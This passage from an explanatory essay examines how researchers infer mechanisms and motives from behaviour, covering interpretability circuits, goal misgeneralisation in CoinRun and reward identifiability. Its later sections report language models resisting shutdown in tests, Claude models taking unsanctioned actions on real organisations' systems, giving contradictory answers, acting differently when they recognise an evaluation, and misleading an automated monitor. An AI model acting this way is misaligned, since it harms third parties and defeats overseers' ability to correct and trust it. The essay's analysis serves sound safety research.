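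Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring circuits exaggerates their faithfulness. The method keeps all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, scoring the strictly shared edges this way raised their accuracy by 85 percentage points. Most of that performance came from edges outside the proposed circuit.

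### One circuit that combines two mechanisms

A single circuit can also hide a real difference. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed examples from two tasks and searched for one circuit. They measured faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every edge disabled. If these give values of 5, 4 and 1 respectively, the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4.

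One of the tasks was addition, and the other was to say which object was in a named box. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each circuit limited to 5% of the model's edges:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for adding numbers and tracking boxes failed on each other's examples, but the circuit from a mixture of the two tasks did well on both. It was mostly a combination of the other two circuits, since 98% of its edges appeared in at least one of them. Someone who saw only the mixture circuit's faithfulness scores could easily conclude that the model uses the same mechanism for both tasks.

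Rai and colleagues suspected that examples of a single task might also involve several mechanisms. They made 32 variants of four tasks, for instance by adding a third person to the name task or changing which box the question asked about. They compared pairs of variants in three models. In 43 of 136 comparisons, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

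The one-way results are hard to interpret because one variant might use everything the other uses and more, or the search might have left out edges that both need. The copying experiment also showed one-way transfer. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, and the other tests showed no separate mechanism. The seven cases where transfer failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, although two circuits limited to 5% of the edges could each omit something that the other variant needs.

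As a remedy, Rai and colleagues grouped examples by which edges seemed to matter for each one before searching for circuits. This separated different tasks completely and largely separated the variants in the seven two-way failures, but the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants in only four of those failures. For most other pairs, the circuits showed no more consistent a pattern than circuits from random groups. The method can suggest where to look for separate mechanisms, but it can't yet establish that they exist.

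### Consistency and specificity

The choice of unit also affects whether a task seems to have one mechanism or many. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined whether circuits for six tasks in five models were consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it damages that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

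They found circuits made of whole components, meaning attention heads and MLP blocks, and circuits made of individual neurons. For the first column below, they took the parts that appeared in at least half of a task's examples and measured how much of a typical example's circuit those parts covered. The second column shows how much more accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit instead of another task's:

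| Circuit made of | Share of an example's circuit that recurs | Additional loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole components | 89% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 4% | 29.4 percentage points |

The component circuits were consistent across examples but hardly specific to each task, so they revealed little about how the model performs any one task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Removing such components impairs performance much as removing the constant neurons did in the capital-city experiment. Neuron circuits were far more task-specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next.

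A second search method gave the same broad contrast but found different parts. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits overlapped by 23% on average. Circuits that the first method found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. The circuit therefore depended more on the method than on the task.

Li and Subramani show that component circuits can be too coarse to distinguish tasks, while neuron circuits may be too fine to describe a task as a whole. A model could use different neurons for the same steps, just as the circuits in the copying experiment used different edges, so the low recurrence of neurons doesn't show that the model uses a new algorithm for every example.

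### What would settle the question

Researchers can show that two circuits are different mechanisms only if they say what each one computes and the two accounts make different predictions. In the name task, one account might be that the circuit finds the repeated name and chooses the other, and a rival account might be that it copies whichever name came second. Both predict "Anna" after "Tom and Anna went to the office, and Tom gave a ring to". If the sentence begins with "Anna and Tom" instead, only the first account still predicts "Anna".

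When two proposed algorithms always give the same final answer, the test has to target an intermediate step, as the interchange interventions on the XOR networks did. If a component stores the repeated name under one of the algorithms, researchers can replace its activation with the one from a sentence where a different name is repeated. If the same swap has the predicted effect in both circuits, they probably contain two versions of the same step. If the circuits respond differently, in ways that their separate algorithms predict, the case for two mechanisms is much stronger. The replacement activations have to come from comparable inputs, because zeroing a component could disrupt both circuits without revealing what either computes.

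Two circuits that perform the same computation might still be separate routes in the model, so that one can keep working without the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not settle this, and say that settling it would require targeted removal of several circuits. Researchers could remove the parts exclusive to each circuit, first separately and then together, while leaving the shared parts intact. If the model fails only when both sets are missing, either set is enough to keep it working.

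That result could still come from a backup that switches on after the damage, or from many small contributions that add up, as they did in Yavuz's experiment. To tell these apart, researchers would need to measure both routes in the undamaged model and track the margin as well as the final answer. A backup would show little activity until the main route was gone. If the result came from many small contributions, the margin would shrink steadily as researchers removed more parts, regardless of where they set the boundary between the two circuits.

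## Inferring an agent's goal from its training behaviour in CoinRun

Claims about a model's motives face the same problem as claims about its circuits, because several goals can fit the same training record. A well-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward. Researchers can have a computer generate as many different levels as they like.

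Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network to make it more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. But the coin was always at the end of the level, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the end required the same actions throughout training. The two goals were like the two inputs that were always equal in the catchment example, so more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished them.

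### Moving the coin

The researchers then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

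The share of coins collected can make an agent that is running to the end of the level look like one that is pursuing the coin clumsily. In *CoinRun* (2023), a study that repeated the experiment, the agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels. But an agent running to the end will often hit the coin by accident, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5% of levels. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving past it, so its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Their own agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

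### More varied training levels

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue a moved coin, and higher percentages increased this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level.

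In another, less encouraging experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese in testing, the mouse still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore fail to learn the intended goal even when its training data distinguish that goal from another, as these data did once the cheese was no longer always in the corner. Training may have put little pressure on the mouse to change, because a mouse that heads for the corner loses little time if the cheese is nearby.

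### Which goal the agents had learned

The CoinRun agents turned out not to be pursuing the coin, but they might have been trying to reach the wall at the end of the level, or just to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going, which supports "move right".

The network also had a second part, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The part that chooses actions, however, behaved as if the goal were to move right. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

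In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape. Nothing in the training record favoured colour or shape, so the preference must have come from the design of the network or the way it learned. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to detect than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback.

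This problem also occurs in networks that are not agents. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that networks with equal scores on ordinary test data can behave differently in stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions. They use "underspecification" to mean that the training data and the usual tests do not determine which of several solutions a network will learn. This is equifinality among trained networks. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, learned the same substitute goal in repeated training runs. This consistency shows that the training method favours a particular goal, but not that the goal is the intended one.

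### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Langosco and colleagues knew the reward and wanted to find out what the agents had learned from it. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer an unknown reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, from behaviour. Researchers usually assume that the agent follows an optimal policy. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy has the highest possible expected total reward. In that total, a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

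Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. If R lists the reward for each state, the policy π is optimal when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The condition means that the agent can never gain by taking action a once and then returning to its policy.

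If every state has the same reward, the left side is zero for every policy, so every policy is optimal. In CoinRun, running to the end of the level and jumping into the lava would both be optimal. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour and doesn't help predict what the agent will do, much as a large enough discrepancy lets any climate simulator pass. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly favours the observed policy over the alternatives, but this is a rule of thumb for picking a candidate and is not evidence that the agent has that reward.

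A different assumption about the agent rules out the constant reward. Many researchers assume that the agent also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, so it usually chooses good actions but sometimes tries others. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward can't explain everything such an agent might do. Under a constant reward, only the bonus would affect the agent's choices, so it would act as randomly as possible. If it reliably runs to the end instead, it must have some other reward.

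### Reward shaping on a three-state path

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had already described an ambiguity that is harder to remove. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, using zero for states where the game ends. Then add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. This is called reward shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

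For example, suppose a path has three states, A, B and C. From A, the agent must go to B. From B, it can go to C, go back to A, or stay. The game ends at C, and reaching C earns 10. Let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be 0 at A, 20 at B and 0 at C:

| Move | Original reward | Amount added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 | 18 |
| B to C | 10 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −20 |
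| Stay at B | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 | −2 |

The original reward pays the agent to reach C, while the new one pays it to reach B and penalises it for reaching C. These are the totals for an agent that is already at B:

| Plan | Original total | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Go to C | 10 | −10 |
| Wait one step, then go to C | 9 | −11 |
| Go back to A, return to B, then go to C | 8.1 | −11.9 |
| Stay at B forever | 0 | −20 |

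Every total falls by 20, so going to C is still the best plan. The same happens on any path, because the agent gains each state's Φ on arrival and loses it on departure, with the same discount. This leaves only the starting state's Φ, which is the same for every plan. Someone watching the agent go from A to B to C therefore can't tell whether it is attracted to C or is only leaving B to avoid a larger penalty.

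The two rewards can still lead to different behaviour if the discount factor changes. Suppose γ drops to 0.5, but the rewards for each move stay as they are in the first table. With the original reward, the agent still goes to C. With the new reward, staying at B forever gives a total of −2 − 1 − 0.5 − … = −4, while going to C gives −10, so the agent stays at B.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured how much ambiguity remains for agents with a bonus for acting unpredictably. All the rewards that produce a policy π have the form

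r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the size of the bonus, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and v can be any function of the state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, and 10 remain undetermined even with unlimited data.

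Recent work has not removed this limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that it arises regardless of the estimation method. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a constraint that selects one reward from all those that fit the agent's behaviour. The answer is then unique because of the constraint, not because of the behaviour.

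### Watching the agent in several environments

Cao and colleagues proved that observers can recover the reward, up to a constant, if they see agents pursue it with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a condition that is easier to check. Two n-state environments together give a system of linear equations with 2n unknowns. The observations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of that system has rank 2n − 1, which for 10 states means 19 independent equations.

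An experimenter who can choose an agent's environments may not need many of them to infer its goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) assumes that the experimenter can decide where every action leads and observe the agent's whole policy. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst ones. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent shows how much it values that state. Each experiment can test many states at once, so about 21 experiments are enough to measure the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the full range.

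Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also studied mazes in which they could only move the walls. An agent that always takes the shortest route to one square may also value another square on the way. Lengthening the route to the usual square can reveal whether the agent will go to the other one instead. The largest reward in their simulations was 10, and even the best single-maze method got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5.

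Rolland and colleagues showed that no number of environments is enough to identify an agent's full reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. An agent may like sunshine, but if it can't affect the weather, none of its choices will show this. Missing this preference won't make predictions of its behaviour less accurate unless the agent later gains some control over the weather.

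Other gaps do affect predictions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers rewards that depend on an action's outcome. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. The agent could value them at 10 and 0, or at 0 and 10, and the action would be worth 5 on average either way. If the first outcome becomes certain in a new environment, the action is worth 10 under the first set of values and 0 under the second. The paper proves that the original behaviour can leave an action's value almost completely undetermined wherever its possible outcomes have changed.

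Behaviour also gives little evidence about situations that never occur. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, when the starting point and rules are fixed, observers cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping or in events that the agent's policy never reaches. Finding a coin in the middle of a level was one such event during CoinRun training.

Skalse and colleagues add that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Some researchers have therefore stopped trying to find the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that observations from suitably different environments can guarantee good behaviour in a new one, even when the reward isn't fully identified. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that would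 make players respond to each other approximately as they do under the true one. This can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies.

### Agents that may not be rational

These results assume that the agent is rational, apart from some randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner, −p, which treats each reward as p would treat its negative. It follows that

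(−p)(−R) = p(R)

An agent that wants to reach the end of the level and plans perfectly behaves exactly like an agent that wants to avoid the end but always chooses the worst action for that goal. Watching them in more levels won't distinguish them, because they act alike in all of them.

Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so the reversed description is about as simple as the original. One of the simplest descriptions is of an agent with no preferences, whose planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a description people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify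 which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. They conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a likely reward, which observation alone can't supply.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants to know the agent's goal. The two descriptions predict the agent's behaviour equally well as long as its planning stays the same, but they imply opposite ways of helping it get what it wants. Their predictions would also differ if further training corrected the planning without changing the reward, because an agent that had been reaching the end of the level by mistake would start to avoid it.

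Besides a trained network's behaviour, engineers know which reward they used and that training favours actions that increase it. This makes a perfectly anti-rational agent implausible, but it doesn't show whether the agent's goal is the coin or the end of the level, because training rewarded both equally.

### Training against rare failures

Since the CoinRun experiments, researchers have looked for training methods that make better use of the few levels where the goals differ. Ordinary training optimises the average reward. If the coin gives a reward of 10 and lies away from the end in only one level in 10,000, an agent that ignores it there loses at most 0.001 per level on average, so training may never correct this behaviour.

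*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative based on regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than the most it could have got. In the rare level, ignoring the coin causes a regret of up to 10. That level still affects training that minimises the largest expected regret, however rare it is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it achieves the smallest possible maximum regret.

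In tests on simple grid worlds, the standard method of training on randomly varied levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Methods that concentrated on high-regret levels were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy the proof requires. They also depend on levels in which the goals lead to different behaviour. If the coin lies at the end of every level the computer can generate, an agent that runs to the end has no regret in any of them.

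## Inferring motive from shutdown tests and real break-ins

The CoinRun researchers knew which two goals their training levels had failed to separate, so they knew to move the coin. Researchers who study language models often start from one worrying act and have to think up the motives that could explain it. *Model Incrimination* (2026) warns that such an act doesn't establish that a model is misaligned (pursuing something its developers did not intend), because confusion can produce the same act. In *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions the further criticism that researchers find these acts by searching for them, so nobody knows how common they are in ordinary use.

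### The shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models, when warned partway through a series of maths problems that they would be shut down, interfered with the shutdown and kept working. At least three explanations fit this behaviour. The model might value its own survival, or it might have a strong drive to finish whatever task it has. Or it might have conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no indication of which takes priority.

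Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to separate these accounts in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice in the middle of the task | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
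| The same, with a statement that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task is complete | 100% |

The last version is the most informative because shutting down after the task still ends the model's existence in the test but no longer keeps it from finishing the task. A model that valued survival should have resisted at least occasionally, while under the other two accounts it would always comply. A model with a strong wish to survive should also have resisted when warned about replacement, but the warning had no such effect.

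The 93% in the first row is the share of runs in which the model did not immediately request the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Even trying to hand in answers early counted as a failure to comply, so the model didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of those runs. In the third version, the researchers both set the priority and told the model how to comply. They had noticed that it sometimes did nothing, apparently in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining the procedure.

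OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version once they had the clearer instructions. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the test offers little evidence of a survival drive, though they allow that a mild preference for survival could exist. They included the warning about replacement only with the clearest instructions, so the test could have missed a preference too weak to override those instructions.

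The other two accounts are harder to separate. A model with no drive to finish the maths would face no conflict between the instructions, so the account based on unclear instructions already assumes some drive to finish. The two accounts differ on how strong that drive is, which can be measured by testing how clear an order has to be before the model gives up the task.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Palisade's later study tested thirteen models, and that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, and fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

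Unclear instructions can't easily explain the 67%, since the instruction had already addressed the conflict. A drive to finish the task that only the most emphatic order can override would explain Grok 4's results better. But the effect of wording is hard to predict. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own test, they worked less well than DeepMind's. Thorstad adds that the problem was largely limited to one of the thirteen models, and that this was a single task in which continuing to work would have caused no significant harm.

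A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that the results also fit a more worrying account. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, the reader argued, so a capable model may work out that it should avoid shutdown but, for now, give more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that, to explain the results, the model only needed to see that this shutdown would stop this task. The reader answered that this was the reasoning that worried people, and that a model would only need to apply it more widely. They agreed about the behaviour in the test but disagreed about what it implied for other situations, which is where claims about motive matter. A test in which shutdown threatened only the model's future tasks would help to distinguish the two accounts. The version with the shutdown after the maths comes close, and the models complied, but they had no further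 work to do.

Researchers running similar tests keep proposing similar lists of motives. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that this behavior might come from imitation of human loyalty in the training data, a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

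### Four incidents in real systems

The shutdown tests took place in invented settings. In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. It disclosed a fourth in September, after a search of about 481 million transcripts. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

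*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, considers several accounts of why the models went on:

- The model sincerely and reasonably believed that everything it could reach was part of a simulation.
- It could have recognised the real internet, but read the evidence in whatever way let it continue.
- It was reckless, and would have continued despite a substantial chance of harming someone.
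- It knew the systems were real but thought it had permission.
- It was hiding what it knew, or pursuing some goal beyond the test.

In July, Anthropic favoured the first account because the models regularly called their surroundings a simulation. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

The clearest result concerns Claude Opus 4.7, which had noted in its reasoning that its target was a real company. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript, with and without edits to what it had seen. Without edits, it acted on the company's system in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the company was a long-established business left the rate nearly unchanged, at 67%. Adding a notice from the company's system that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and in most of those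 cases the model read from the system without changing anything. When a note from the test's operator forbade access, the rate was zero. This model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission, and hardly at all on whether the target was real.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 did call its surroundings simulated in its reasoning. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, the researchers showed each piece of output the model had received, without context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from about 1% of them during the incident. It could evidently recognize the signs but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

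This result makes an honest mistake less plausible but doesn't rule it out. Unlike the copies, the incident model had instructions saying it had no internet access, and anyone who trusts such a statement should read ambiguous evidence differently. Anthropic's case for bias is stronger because the model's answers changed with things irrelevant to whether the internet was real. When the researchers paused the transcript and asked about possible real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 27% of the time if they described the answer as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise.

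### Belief and concern

To test for recklessness, Anthropic made the signs of a real system more obvious just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan. The share of reruns in which the model said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, as before. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the connection led to the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

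Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. That is a reasonable reading, but a decision to continue depends on two unknowns, how likely the model thinks harm is and how much it cares. Suppose a model continues as long as the probability that the systems are real, multiplied by the weight it gives to harming them, is below 1. Here are two invented models:

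| | Mistaken model | Reckless model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability it assigns to "real" | 5% | 50% |
| Weight it gives to harm | 10 | 1.5 |
| Product | 0.5, continues | 0.75, continues |
| Product if certain the systems are real | 10, stops | 1.5, stops |
| Product if convinced the odds are even | 5, stops | 0.75, continues |

Both continue in the incident and both stop when the evidence is unambiguous, so we can't tell them apart from those two observations. We could if we had evidence that moved the model's belief to a known value in between. The reruns at 88% come close, but a model can say that a system might be real while thinking it very unlikely. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability at 5%, and when the researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%.

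Evidence from a separate incident favours recklessness more strongly. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person it was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the test. With about four pieces added, the model said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet with all 16, it continued in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack to those 16 pieces,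 it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If the model's answers expressed the belief it acted on, the first column of the table can't describe the model. But its answers and actions may come from different habits. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training to avoid harm may carry over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. In that case, the model wasn't consistently mistaken or indifferent, and there may be no single answer to what it "really" believed.

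Another possible explanation is momentum, where a model continues a task because it has already started, even without a strong wish to finish. Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were within the scope of the test. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a report on diagnosing such behaviour, found something similar in DeepSeek R1, whose deception reflected a tendency to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it.

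### What the verdict rests on

Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways, biased reasoning and recklessness, but that they stayed within the task and "never attempted to conceal evidence" of their actions. The reruns support the finding of recklessness because they show what the models did when the researchers changed one thing. The finding about concealment rests instead on a search of the transcripts, which revealed no attempt to hide anything, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

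That search is good evidence about what the models did, but weaker evidence about whether they were candid. The assessment contains signs that Mythos 5 was not always candid. Besides the effect of the private note, the model gave contradictory answers when questioned, so at least one can't have been an honest report. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. A hidden goal would also have been hard to detect here, because a model with a different goal could have had good reason to complete the exercise anyway.

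The other incidents fit less well with a drive to finish the task. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its test eight times after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command for giving up didn't work. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment switched the machine off. When Anthropic replayed that moment with an instruction that allowed the model to give up without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time. Both models had carried on partly because they had no working way to stop.

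The research model also shows why it is risky to infer a motive from one run. It eventually recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic describing this in July as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Anyone who concluded from the original transcript that the model was conscientious would have been relying on a rare outcome.

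Some outside commentators thought motive was the wrong subject. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos after the July disclosure, treated the incidents mainly as a failure of containment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also attributed them to the open connection rather than to a model deciding to break out. They are right about how the models reached the internet, and a properly isolated test would have prevented all four incidents. But all the runs had the open connection, so it can't explain why one model responded to signs that it lacked permission while another continued despite strong signs that its targets were real.

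A more serious reservation is that Anthropic was assessing its own products. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis, and engaged the evaluation organisation METR to investigate independently. AISI has already provided some outside support by finding the same pattern of biased reasoning in an incident from its own tests, although it worked closely with Anthropic and the two shared their findings.

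### When a model can recognise a test

A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested will have the same record on tests they recognise, however many we run. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 100 test runs. If it took all of them for real use, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful behaviour in such situations is below about 3%. If it recognised 90 of them as tests, only the other ten tell us how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and with the same confidence we can say only that its rate there is below about 26%.

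Harmful behaviour in a simulation is also hard to interpret when the model recognises the simulation, because the model might behave properly if it believed the situation was real. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly said that the situation was fake in some way. But Mythos 5 also said this during the real incidents, and there it was wrong. For that reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that it knows it is in one.

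Good results are harder to interpret. In AISI's replay, Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Anthropic models. The investigators suspect this was partly because it was more aware that its alignment might be under evaluation, and such awareness generally led models not to attack. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the conclusions.

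Anthropic attributes the lower rates of biased reasoning in its newer models to changes in training, and has some direct evidence. It took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with more exercises that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. The exercises changed the model's behaviour, but Anthropic measured the change in simulated scenarios, so they might have taught the model better judgement, a better sense of when a scenario is testing its judgement, or both.

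Better simulations can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes a way of building test scenarios that none of the models tested could reliably tell from records of real use. Good behaviour in such a scenario is much stronger evidence, but the result applies to the models available in April 2026, and a newer one may notice what they missed. UK AISI also tested whether models would carry on with sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none, but the institute advises caution because models increasingly recognise evaluations and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

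### Stated reasoning and internal measurements

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which CoinRun agents could not do. In the shutdown tests, this text was a good guide to motive, though not a direct view of it. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after an advance instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. That suggested changing the priority of the instructions, and the change had the predicted effect. But Gemini's reasoning also sometimes considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, and ignoring the notice for that reason would not be defiance. This appeared in 33% of the failures to comply without the advance instruction, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures with it.

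In the incidents, the stated reasoning misled its readers. Anthropic tested an automated monitor, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it was included, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which models attacked included any explicit thought about harm.

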